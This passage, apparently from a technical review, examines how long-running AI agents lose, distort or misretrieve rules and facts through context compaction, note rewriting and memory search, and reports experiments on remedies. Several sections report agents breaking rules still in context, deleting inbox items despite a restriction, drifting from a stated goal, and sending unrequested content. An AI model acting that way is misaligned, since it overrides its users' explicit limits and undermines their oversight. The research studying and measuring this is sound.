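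If training has given a model a tendency that nobody intended, that tendency also survives every compaction, which matters for the later question of whether an agent can follow one plan for weeks. However, a disposition is much less specific than a plan. For example, the weights may make an agent cautious with customer data, but they do not contain the list of customers it has contacted this week.

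Trained dispositions can also override a written rule that is still in the agent's context. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests in a row. Some of the code contained comments against the rule. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. When the comments favoured the check, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but had broken it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed no such drift.

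The pattern had exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without such comments, and Grok Code Fast 1 was more easily persuaded to give up privacy than to protect it. The three models were small and the comments were deliberately persuasive, but the results show that a model can break a rule even while the rule is in its context.

### Putting rules back word for word

A harness can avoid the loss with Chen's method, constraint pinning, which stores each rule separately and inserts its exact wording after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The method still worked when the harness pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one. It also did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

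A system prompt that the harness never compacts gives the same protection. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of company policies in the system prompt, but it increased them by 50 points when the policy came from a user message, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 from a tool's output. However, the system prompt does not protect rules that users add during a run.

The harness must therefore recognize new rules as they arrive. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any rule into a list, which the harness then added to the summary. With this list, 90% to 95% of the rules survived. The researchers also asked an agent to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. The agent chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with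 the list.

Pinning works only for rules that someone has put into words, so it cannot preserve an unstated understanding between a user and an agent. The harness also has to remove a rule when the user withdraws it, or the rule becomes a stale entry. The agent may still disobey a pinned rule. In the inbox experiment, repeating the restriction right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

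Even so, pinning can keep an explicit rule from fading over a run of several weeks, provided that the harness has recognized the rule. The harness copies the stored original at each compaction, so the wording is the same after 180 compactions as after one.

### Plans that turn into facts

Summaries drop rules and also add material. When a prompt asks for next steps, the summarizer has to infer where the task stands and what should happen next. The agent then receives these inferences alongside facts from tool results and cannot tell the two apart. The summaries in CompAct-Bench often contained such guesses.

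Min and Chen studied this problem in OpenClaw's summaries. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a set of 90 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and checked whether the information in each of 26,881 summary entries came from a tool result or the previous summary. If it came from neither, the entry counted as unsupported. They found that 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-do items were unsupported.

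In a sample with correctness labels, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. A correct entry can lack support because it came from the user's instruction, which did not count as a source, or because it is a plan, which a tool result is unlikely to contain. But incorrect entries can make a run fail. Of 35 failed runs, 29 went wrong when the agent carried out a particular summary entry. Tool results supported only four of those entries and contradicted three.

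In 15 of these runs, the summary changed the meaning of the instruction. One user asked the agent to send a friend a list of movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. The original instruction was still in the context, so preserving the goal word for word does not prevent this kind of error. However, the sample is small, with the 35 failures coming from only ten task scenarios, and language models did the tracing.

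Plans also seldom pass from one summary to the next unchanged. Only about a fifth of the decisions and to-do items in one summary reappeared in the next. Some of the others were finished, and some may have been reworded, which the matching method would miss. But each summary also contained about four new or repeated items without a source. An agent that keeps its plan only in its summary therefore partly works out the plan again at each compaction.

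### Checking entries against their source

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, filters each summary before the agent sees it:

1. The program splits the summary into entries and searches the tool results for passages related to each one.
2. A separate model, Jev, estimates the probability that the entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary, and not only plans or interpretations.
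3. The program deletes entries with a probability below 50% and leaves the others unchanged.

The check runs at every compaction and costs less than $0.002 per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Filtered summaries |
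|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 points. Average success per attempt improved less, by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings, and fell by one point in the fourth. The filter mainly made success more consistent.

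These results may not carry over to work that lasts for weeks. Min and Chen triggered compaction at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and each task had a single instruction that the agent could always see. The filter could safely delete most to-do items because the agent could work them out again from that instruction. A plan developed over weeks may be impossible to reconstruct from the original instruction, and the filter might delete the intentions it depends on. Writing the plan to a file should help, since the file's contents count as a tool result whenever the agent opens it.

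### Drift while the goal is still in view

An agent can also depart from a goal even if it never loses the goal's text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report*, using models that are now old. An agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt set the fund's goal of minimizing carbon emissions. The agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then notice when that step was complete and return to the emissions goal.

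Longer periods of seeking profit made all four models drift more. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Agents generally drifted more by failing to undo earlier purchases than by making the wrong new ones.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction does not seem to be the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

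Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept to the goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations, despite messages urging them to change course. But several continued in the wrong direction when they took over a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered, so the effect depends on the task.

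Compaction could reduce this drift or prolong it. It removes many of the examples of past behaviour that an agent might imitate, much as it removed failed attempts in the web-search experiments. But if the summary presents the drifted behaviour as the current plan, the agent may continue it with no sign that anything has changed. Neither trading experiment tested this. Their longest histories were somewhat over 100,000 tokens, equivalent to less than three hours of the week-long agent's work.

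## What repeated rewriting does to stored notes

If each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability r, the fact survives k rewrites with probability r^k. The table applies this formula to the 45 compactions in a week and the 180 in four weeks from the earlier illustration.

| Chance that one rewrite keeps the fact | After 45 rewrites | After 180 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 64% | 16% |
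| 99.9% | 96% | 84% |

A retention rate of 99% per rewrite is hard to distinguish from 99.9% in a test with only a few rewrites, but over a month an agent would lose most of its notes at 99% and keep most of them at 99.9%. Measured rates vary a lot. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that most models kept between 92% and 100% of their computed values at each rewrite of the working memory. At 92%, about 2% of the values would survive a week of rewrites.

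The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold in practice: every fact has the same chance of survival, and each fact survives or is lost independently of the others.

### Why losses do not follow the formula

Suppose that every summary repeats the most prominent half of an agent's facts, and that each of the other facts has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite. The first rewrite keeps 95% of the facts on average, as in the top row of the table. But after 45 rewrites, the agent still has slightly more than half of its facts instead of 10%. It keeps all the prominent ones and almost none of the others, half of which disappear within the first seven rewrites.

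Damage from repeated document editing slows in a similar way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make a complex change to a real document and then reverse it, ten times in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% for similarity to the original after the first round and 73.1% after the tenth. If every round had done the same proportional damage, its final score would have been 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 96.8% and ended at 80.9%, compared with the 72% that constant proportional damage would have produced. Perhaps the early rounds damaged the parts that were easiest to get wrong, which left less to damage later.

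These models had the whole document in context and no reason to shorten it, so the losses came from editing alone. The losses also depended on the material, and 17 of the 19 models made no lasting errors in Python code.

Facts can also disappear together. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts about a software project, deleted the file that contained them, and had the model audit code through 108 compactions. The first summary omitted all ten. They reappeared once, when one of the agent's searches happened to bring them back into its context. The next two summaries included all ten, and the one after that included none.

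In a second run, the harness inserted the facts again after each of 138 compactions. Of the summaries, 53 contained all ten facts and 85 contained none. No summary in either run contained only some of the facts, which would be almost impossible if each fact survived independently. An average survival rate can therefore hide whether a summary tends to lose a few items from a list or the whole list. Saha did each run only once, with a small model.

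Repeated rewriting doesn't always preserve the most important facts. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarized research papers in chains, each working from the previous summary. The studies' outcomes and conclusions suffered most, while less important information often became more prominent. The summarizers were human, but agents that rewrite their notes may also lose more than trivial details.

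Some memory systems try to control which details they lose. *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs the model to retell past events in less detail at each consolidation but to carry established knowledge forward without shortening it. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) consolidated a memory of about 300 linked items 20 times in a row. Retention of rare facts fell by roughly 12% to 13%, or about 0.7% per cycle, and the share of invented content did not grow. If that rate held, about 73% of the rare facts would survive 45 cycles and 29% would survive 180, so even a fairly stable system could lose most of them within a month.

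### The data-processing inequality

A result from information theory limits what any chain of summaries can preserve. Let X be the agent's history before the first compaction, S₁ the first summary, and S₂ the second, which the model writes from S₁ and not from X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits that one provides about the other. In words, processing a text cannot add information about its source. The same holds for every later summary, so the information about X can only stay constant or fall. This generalizes the earlier point that each further compaction can only discard more.

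A rewrite that copies a rule word for word loses none of it, so the inequality does not force a loss at every step. The inequality is also about information rather than usefulness. A rewrite that removes clutter can improve a model's work even though the new text contains less information.

The second summary also covers new events, which the simple version leaves out. If N is everything the agent has seen since the first compaction, the complete statement is

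I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁) + I(X; N | S₁).

The last term is the information that N adds about the old history beyond what the summary already contains. It is zero unless the new events include more information about the past, as when the agent reopens an old file, repeats a test or searches the raw log. In those cases, the second summary can contain details that the first lacked.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested this difference with a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory as it read. With an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95% of the facts however often it compacted. With only its summaries, it recalled 33% to 56%, and did worst when it compacted most often. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of compactions. Their results support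 this only weakly, because the summaries had lost about half of the facts at every frequency.

A harness can compact context by selecting material from the complete archive for each new request instead of shortening its previous selection. The harness in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) works this way. In coding sessions, 18% of the blocks it selected from the ninth turn onward were ones it had left out of the preceding context.

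### Lessons rewritten after every task

Memory stores often contain lessons as well as facts. Consolidation turns the records of many past tasks into general advice, which the agent keeps revising as it works. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested whether the advice survives this revision. The experiments gave models the same records under three schedules:

- **One pass:** the model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once.
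- **Grouped:** the model writes lessons separately for each type of task, and a program joins them.
- **Streaming:** the model receives the records in small batches and updates its existing lessons after each batch, as a continuously working agent would.

The records were the same, so any difference comes from how the model processed them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, streaming the records led to scores 17 to 38 percentage points lower than processing them in one pass. Grouping the records by task type worked better than mixing them.

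Lessons drawn from more experience were sometimes worse. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

The best-known result comes from 19 puzzles in which the solver must work out how to transform a coloured grid. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then received correct solutions to the same puzzles one at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, it solved only 10 of the 19 (53%). With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its detailed results show that this is roughly the success rate.

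The contrast was much smaller across ten repeats of the experiment. The average was 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streaming, so one-pass consolidation did not reliably stay at the ceiling.

The perfect score without memory was probably partly luck too. The researchers also tested a larger set, all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, and it averaged 58.5%. If the model could always solve 19 of them, the average would have been at least 79%. The larger set is therefore a better guide to the size of the damage.

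| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of streaming | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds of streaming | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, far more often than the average without memory. The lessons helped with some puzzles but kept the model from solving others. After ten rounds, it solved the puzzles it could still solve only about 64% of the time, so further rewriting had also removed much of the benefit.

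### Agents that manage their own notes

A fixed schedule may force a model to rewrite lessons it would otherwise leave unchanged. The researchers therefore let four models inspect, revise or delete anything in their notes, running each in the OpenCode harness at maximum reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates | Final score compared with no memory |
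|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 | 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 | 8 points higher |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 | the same |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 | 10 points lower |

All four models improved at first, reached their best score after 32 to 128 updates, and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its score without memory. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing even at its best, perhaps because it already solved most of the puzzles unaided.

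The drops from the peak look somewhat larger than they are, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. GPT-5.5 also ended only five puzzles below its score with no memory, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for four declines in a row, two of which were 22 points each.

This experiment involved many more updates than the 180 compactions in a month of continuous work. However, the updates were about short, separate puzzles, whereas an agent on a long project would be updating notes about connected work. The decline shows that lessons can deteriorate over hundreds of revisions, but not how quickly a project's notes would deteriorate.

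### Three ways in which lessons go wrong

The first cause is wrong grouping, in which the model combines lessons from tasks that follow different rules. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles of six kinds and ended with a single memory entry, which described how to find a frame, delete everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. When the model then faced a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, it applied those steps and failed all ten test grids. Without memory, it wrote a short program that passed all ten.

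The model could tell the six kinds of puzzle apart given enough time. When it was free to keep solved examples, it eventually stored some of every kind, but this took 568 examples. Under forced consolidation, it had to combine examples long before that.

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In the household simulation, the small model GPT-5-nano revised a set of notes 200 times. After 20 revisions, the notes still contained the advice that cooling or cleaning an object is usually simpler than heating it, because the agent can use the fridge or sink directly. After 200, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 remaining entries were instructions to always light targets with a desk lamp, which matters in only one sixth of the tasks. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final notes, and 19 without notes.

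The third cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of examples. When the puzzles all came from one family, the lessons came to describe the particular puzzles the model had seen instead of the method for solving them. The model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A project lasting several weeks could also be a narrow stream, and its lessons might work well until the project changes.

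### Which part of an update does the damage

To locate the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Success after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
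| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model did worst when it could edit its lessons. Letting it delete whole entries improved the result, so lost information alone does not explain the problem. Seeing the old lessons also did harm, probably because their mistakes influenced the new lessons. The harm from seeing old lessons disappeared when each update used eight examples instead of one.

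The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the model first turns an example into a lesson. But the examples in the bottom row contained program code. With examples in ordinary language, the model scored 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons it had written once and never revised. Turning examples into lessons may therefore have lowered the score very little.

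Fewer, larger updates also helped. When rewriting was allowed, the model scored 59.0% if it processed 32 examples at a time and 43.2% if it processed them one at a time. For a long-running agent, this favours a larger context window and fewer compactions, although longer histories produce less consistent summaries.

Some of the harm comes from the model relying too much on the lessons. When the model was given a set of damaged lessons, an automatic method for improving prompts raised its success rate from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it selected told the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

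### Context collapse

Sometimes a single rewrite destroys most of an agent's notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "context collapse" in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their agent rewrote all its notes at each step as it worked on AppWorld tasks. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without notes.

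A similar collapse occurred in the household simulation, where one update merged 50 entries into a single general procedure. The notes shrank from 48,506 characters to 1,960, and Qwen3.5-27B went from completing 37 of 48 tasks to 24.

An average survival rate doesn't show the risk of such a collapse. Nobody has measured how often collapses happen, but even a 1% chance at each rewrite would mean a 36% chance of at least one in 45 rewrites and an 84% chance in 180.

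Zhang and colleagues prevent full rewrites by storing each lesson as a separate entry with its own identifier. A model proposes small additions or changes, and an ordinary program merges them into the store. On agent tasks, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested by an average of 10.6%. But it did not remove the longer-term decline. When *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested the same method on AppWorld over 400 steps, success fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

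### Keeping the episodes beside the lessons

An agent can keep the record of each past task (an episode) and consult it directly instead of replacing it with lessons. In four repetitions of the household test, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with the episodes in its context. With three methods that turned the same episodes into lessons, it succeeded between 57.1% and 75.3% of the time.

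Lessons did better than episodes in some cases. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with lessons from Agentic Context Engineering and 59% to 70% with various selections of episodes. But when models could choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating their puzzle solutions, they mostly kept them. Switching off consolidation worked at least as well as leaving the choice to the model.

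The episodes in the household and AppWorld comparisons were summaries that a model had written once and never revised, not raw logs. The results therefore support leaving a note alone after writing it as much as they support storing everything in full. An agent on a long project could leave its notes alone fairly easily by adding dated entries to a file instead of rewriting it.

The drawback of storing episodes is that the stored history keeps growing. In the puzzle experiments, 400 problems with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, so roughly 1,600 would fill a million-token context window. The agent in the earlier illustration produces 6.7 million tokens of history in a week, so it would have to select which episodes to read and might miss the one it needs. The researchers accept that storing episodes cannot be a complete long-term solution, because applying old experience to new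 problems eventually requires some abstraction.

Never rewriting notes can also fail. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent whose text memory a model rewrote each night. At the end, the agent recalled 76% of the tested information, compared with 14% without the rewriting.

Several recent designs therefore combine the two. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends linking each lesson to the episodes behind it, so that the agent can check and correct the lesson. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lets an agent revise its notes and current plan but keeps the recorded history unchanged. Both let the agent go back to the original record, which is X in the inequality.

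Saha's second run shows what can happen to a plan without such a route. The ten facts reached the agent intact after all 138 compactions because the harness kept inserting them from a separate store. But the list assigning files to phases of the audit existed only in the conversation. The agent skipped two of the sixteen phases and invented a new numbering, and late in the run it was working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206" of an audit that covered 64 files. Each summary repeated the false numbering, and the work the agent did under that numbering gave the next summary more apparent evidence for it. A file containing the original list would have let the agent check its position.

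## Entries that are not found or are out of date

An agent can also make mistakes when the information it needs is still in storage. In a retrieval miss, the agent fails to find an entry that is in the memory store or the raw log. A stale entry was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, so an agent that finds it may act on outdated information. Unlike the losses in the earlier sections, these errors could still be corrected by a better search or a check against newer information.

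### Three ways to search and how each one misses

Many memory systems search by embedding similarity. A model converts each entry into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the query in the same way and returns the entries whose lists are closest to the query's. This can match texts that are worded differently, but it has trouble distinguishing entries that closely resemble each other. For example, if an agent is moving databases for two customers and keeps nearly identical notes on both, a query about the second customer's backups may return the first customer's schedule, because little except the name differs.

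Keyword search compares the words themselves. BM25, a standard formula, scores an entry higher when it contains more of the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search works well for names and error codes, but a search for "login problem" misses a note that says "authentication fails".

An agent can also run the search itself, often with grep, a program that prints every line matching a given pattern. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) points out that in command-line harnesses, the agent chooses the search terms, options and files for each command. It can read the results and try again with other words. But it has to suspect that there is something to find. An agent that has forgotten a customer's ban on weekend maintenance has no reason to search for "weekend".

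*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces a case where retrieval failed. The question was "How many different doctors did I visit?", and the answer was spread over three of 45 past conversations, which mentioned a Dr. Smith, a Dr. Patel and a Dr. Lee. Neither the embedding search nor the keyword search selected any of the three. A simple system that read only the ten conversations closest by embedding answered that the user had recorded no doctor visits. A wider embedding search found all three conversations, and the model then counted correctly.

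Misses are also common when the evidence is spread across several places. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, put the reason for a change in one conversation and the new value in another. With ordinary retrieval, a model gave the current value in 1 of 12 cases (8.3%). When supplied with the right conversations, it did so in 11 of 12 (91.7%). With so few cases, the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. *EvalMem* (2026) traced the errors of seven memory systems to the operations that caused them, most often retrieval.

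### A complete log with a search tool

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested how well an agent does when no entry ever leaves storage, so only the search can fail. Its system, GrepMem, summarizes the context as usual but also keeps the raw log as plain text. After the first compaction, the agent can search this log by pattern and count the matching lines.

The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B separately under five memory strategies, each with a context window of about 33,000 tokens. The strategy that kept everything and stopped when the window was full scored close to zero on the tasks below. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the other four after training.

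| Strategy | Exact values | Service logs | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide old tool results | 20.7 | 6.6 | 34.8 |
| Summaries only | 13.9 | 6.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, notepad and searchable messages (MemGPT) | 99.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Summaries and searchable log (GrepMem) | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.9 |

The first two columns come from ContextBench, in which the agent reads a stream of up to 968,000 tokens and learns the questions only afterwards. It must give the value stored under a certain key, or find and count particular lines in a service log. Summaries are bound to fail here, for the same reason they failed on the list of 15,000 web addresses. Search does very well, partly because each question contains the string to search for. The older MemGPT design also keeps every message searchable and did slightly better on exact values. It did worse on service logs, probably because its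 search matches only fixed strings and counts whole messages instead of lines.

In the research task, the agent had to answer three hard questions using a collection of 100,000 documents, and it compacted its context about 25 times. GrepMem scored 8.8 points higher than summaries. The agent knew the questions from the start, so its summaries could keep what mattered, and much of the difficulty was in finding and combining documents it had not yet read. A log of past work helps only with findings the agent made and then dropped.

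Even the 8.8 points may overstate the benefit. Training lowered the summaries-only agent's score by 7 points, from 45.2%, and raised GrepMem's by 6 points, from 40.9%, so GrepMem after training beat the untrained summarizer by less than 2 points. In a further test on recordings of agents at work, GrepMem led by only 0.9 points, a difference within the noise. Many questions in that test concerned causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

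### Why one search is seldom enough

In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent keyword search over unedited chat logs. The agent could search up to four times, filter by date, and skip conversations it had already seen. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 58.2% over six sets of questions, compared with 48.8% for a single keyword search and 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, the best system that organizes memories in advance.

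Repeated searching mattered more in longer histories. With GPT-5-mini, limiting the agent to one search lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 84.7% on histories of about 115,000 tokens, and from 89.3% to 68.9% on histories of about 500,000. Replacing keyword search with embedding search lowered accuracy on the longer histories to 82.2%. The set of longer histories has only 15 questions, so these drops to 68.9% and 82.2% amount to about three questions and one question, respectively.

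### When old entries make memory worse than none

A search can also return an entry that is out of date. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that stores which tool worked for each type of task. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases, and the third phase fully reversed which tools were correct, without notice. In that phase, an agent that kept all its entries succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. A second version with real files and programs gave nearly the same figures.

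Zhou and colleagues also state when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval returns a stale entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the gain in success from entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if

ξη > b.

For example, if 40% of searches return a stale entry and the agent follows half of those, stale entries lower performance by 20 percentage points. Correct entries must raise performance by more than that for memory to be worthwhile.

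The TEPA system retires entries that stop working. Each entry has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. When results contradict the value often enough, TEPA moves the entry to an archive that ordinary searches do not reach. This raised success during the reversal to 95%, and most of the remaining failures came in the few tasks before an old entry was retired. The rule has to give recent results extra weight. TEPA also estimates an entry's overall reliability from s successes and f failures as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and retires the entry if this falls below 0.3. An entry with 40 past successes would need 95 failures to fall that far, whereas the rule for recent results can act after three failures.

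Overwriting an old value with the newest one did no better than keeping everything, at 21%. In this simulation, a new value entered memory only after a success, and an agent that kept choosing the old tool rarely had the success needed to correct its memory. In a separate test with a language model, where the new facts were stated outright, overwriting worked as well as TEPA (89% for both, compared with 58% for keeping everything).

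The 95% success rate was achieved under favourable conditions, with a fixed-rule program acting as the agent and the researchers supplying the keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, success fell to 78%. On the longest history in the language-model test, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while keeping every entry gave 35% correct answers. Retiring entries therefore works well when the system can tell which entry new evidence concerns, which is much harder with free-form project notes.

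### Why finding the new version does not settle it

A model can give an outdated answer even when it sees both the old and new versions of a fact. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models four numbered statements, always including the newest version of the fact, and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an older version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 44.6% and the newer Qwen3-14B to 87.8%. In every new error, the model gave the old value. Both models are small, and the old values were often true in the real world while the new ones were invented, which may have made the models more likely to give the old ones.

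New information often does not mention the entry it makes obsolete. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work and months later says they have broken a leg, without mentioning cycling. A software agent faces the same problem when an upgrade makes its notes about workarounds obsolete. Across 400 such cases, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10%, though these systems ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

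The wording of the question made a large difference. When a new message changed the same attribute as an old one, such as a home address, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly whether the old fact still held, but objected only 30% of the time if the question assumed the old fact was still true. The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for more than three quarters of these two kinds of question but still usually answered wrongly. When new evidence arrived, LightMem marked only 3.3% of the outdated entries it had found as needing an update.

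Chao and colleagues' prototype checks related entries whenever it stores a new one, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *PACMI* (2026) notes that outdated entries can still be useful as history. Marking them as outdated is therefore safer than deleting them.

### Refusing valid updates and accepting bad ones

A system that readily replaces old entries may also replace correct ones. Ding and Wu's test, MemProbe, measures both this error and the failure to replace outdated entries. In half of its 56 short histories, a reliable source corrects a fact and the system should update its entry. In the other half, the challenge is a rumour, a guess or a statement about something else, and the system should keep its entry. The six systems tested all used the same model to answer questions from their stored memories.

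| Memory system | Wrong answers after a valid update | Wrong answers after an unreliable challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Cognee | 25.0% | 11.6% |
| LangMem | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Graphiti | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| MemoryOS | 45.5% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 71.4% | 45.5% |

These figures include wrong answers about earlier values, sources and the order of events, so they overstate how often a system kept or adopted the wrong current value. Still, the systems that handled updates badly also handled unreliable challenges badly, so a trade-off between the two errors does not explain the ranking. The ranking seems to depend more on what each system kept of the original conversation. With Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, the model answered questions about sources correctly 17.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% when it read the full history. Without the source, an agent cannot tell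 a customer's correction from a passing guess. With A-MEM, the model answered 88.4% of all questions correctly, almost the same as with the full history (88.8%).

### Long-term memory benchmarks and their length

The best-known test of long-term memory is LongMemEval, which asks 500 questions about long chat histories. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) collects vendors' own scores, which range from 71.2% for Zep to 92.0% for Maximem's Synap, but different vendors used different models to answer the questions and grade the answers.

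Outside measurements are lower. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which reuses results from another research group, Zep scored 38.3% and Mem0 36.0% with GPT-4o-mini on a version of the test. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) measured 59.4% for Mem0 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model scored 66.6% when it read the whole history. The answering model accounts for part of these differences, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. But the DeepSeek-V4-Flash results show that a model can score lower with a memory product than without one when the history fits into its context window.

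The top scores on the short version of LongMemEval are now close to the maximum. Chanhnourack's system answered 479 and 475 of the 500 questions correctly in two runs, although he had developed it on the same questions. When the same judge model graded one set of answers again, three verdicts changed, so differences of a few questions between the top systems mean little.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that covers agents instead of chats. It has 451 questions about recordings of agents using websites, such as how a certain form behaves or which steps complete an order. The best standard retrieval method scored 51.0% on histories of 25 million tokens and 45.9% on histories of 115 million. OpenAI's Codex, which searched the recordings as ordinary files, scored 69.9% on the shorter histories and 68.7% on the longer ones. With added instructions and tools,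 it scored 74.9% and 70.1%. The comparison favours Codex because it ran on a stronger model. Codex took about three minutes per question, while standard retrieval took a fraction of a second.

The next table converts the length of several tests into working time for the agent in the earlier illustration, which adds 40,000 tokens an hour. AMA-Bench is the set of agent recordings on which GrepMem gained little. BEAM, which Wu and colleagues include in their overview, consists of very long chats.

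| Test | Tokens of history | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench | 57,000 on average | 1.4 hours |
| LongMemEval, short version | 115,000 | 3 hours |
| ContextBench | up to 968,000 | 1 day |
| LongMemEval, long version | 1.5 million | 1.5 days |
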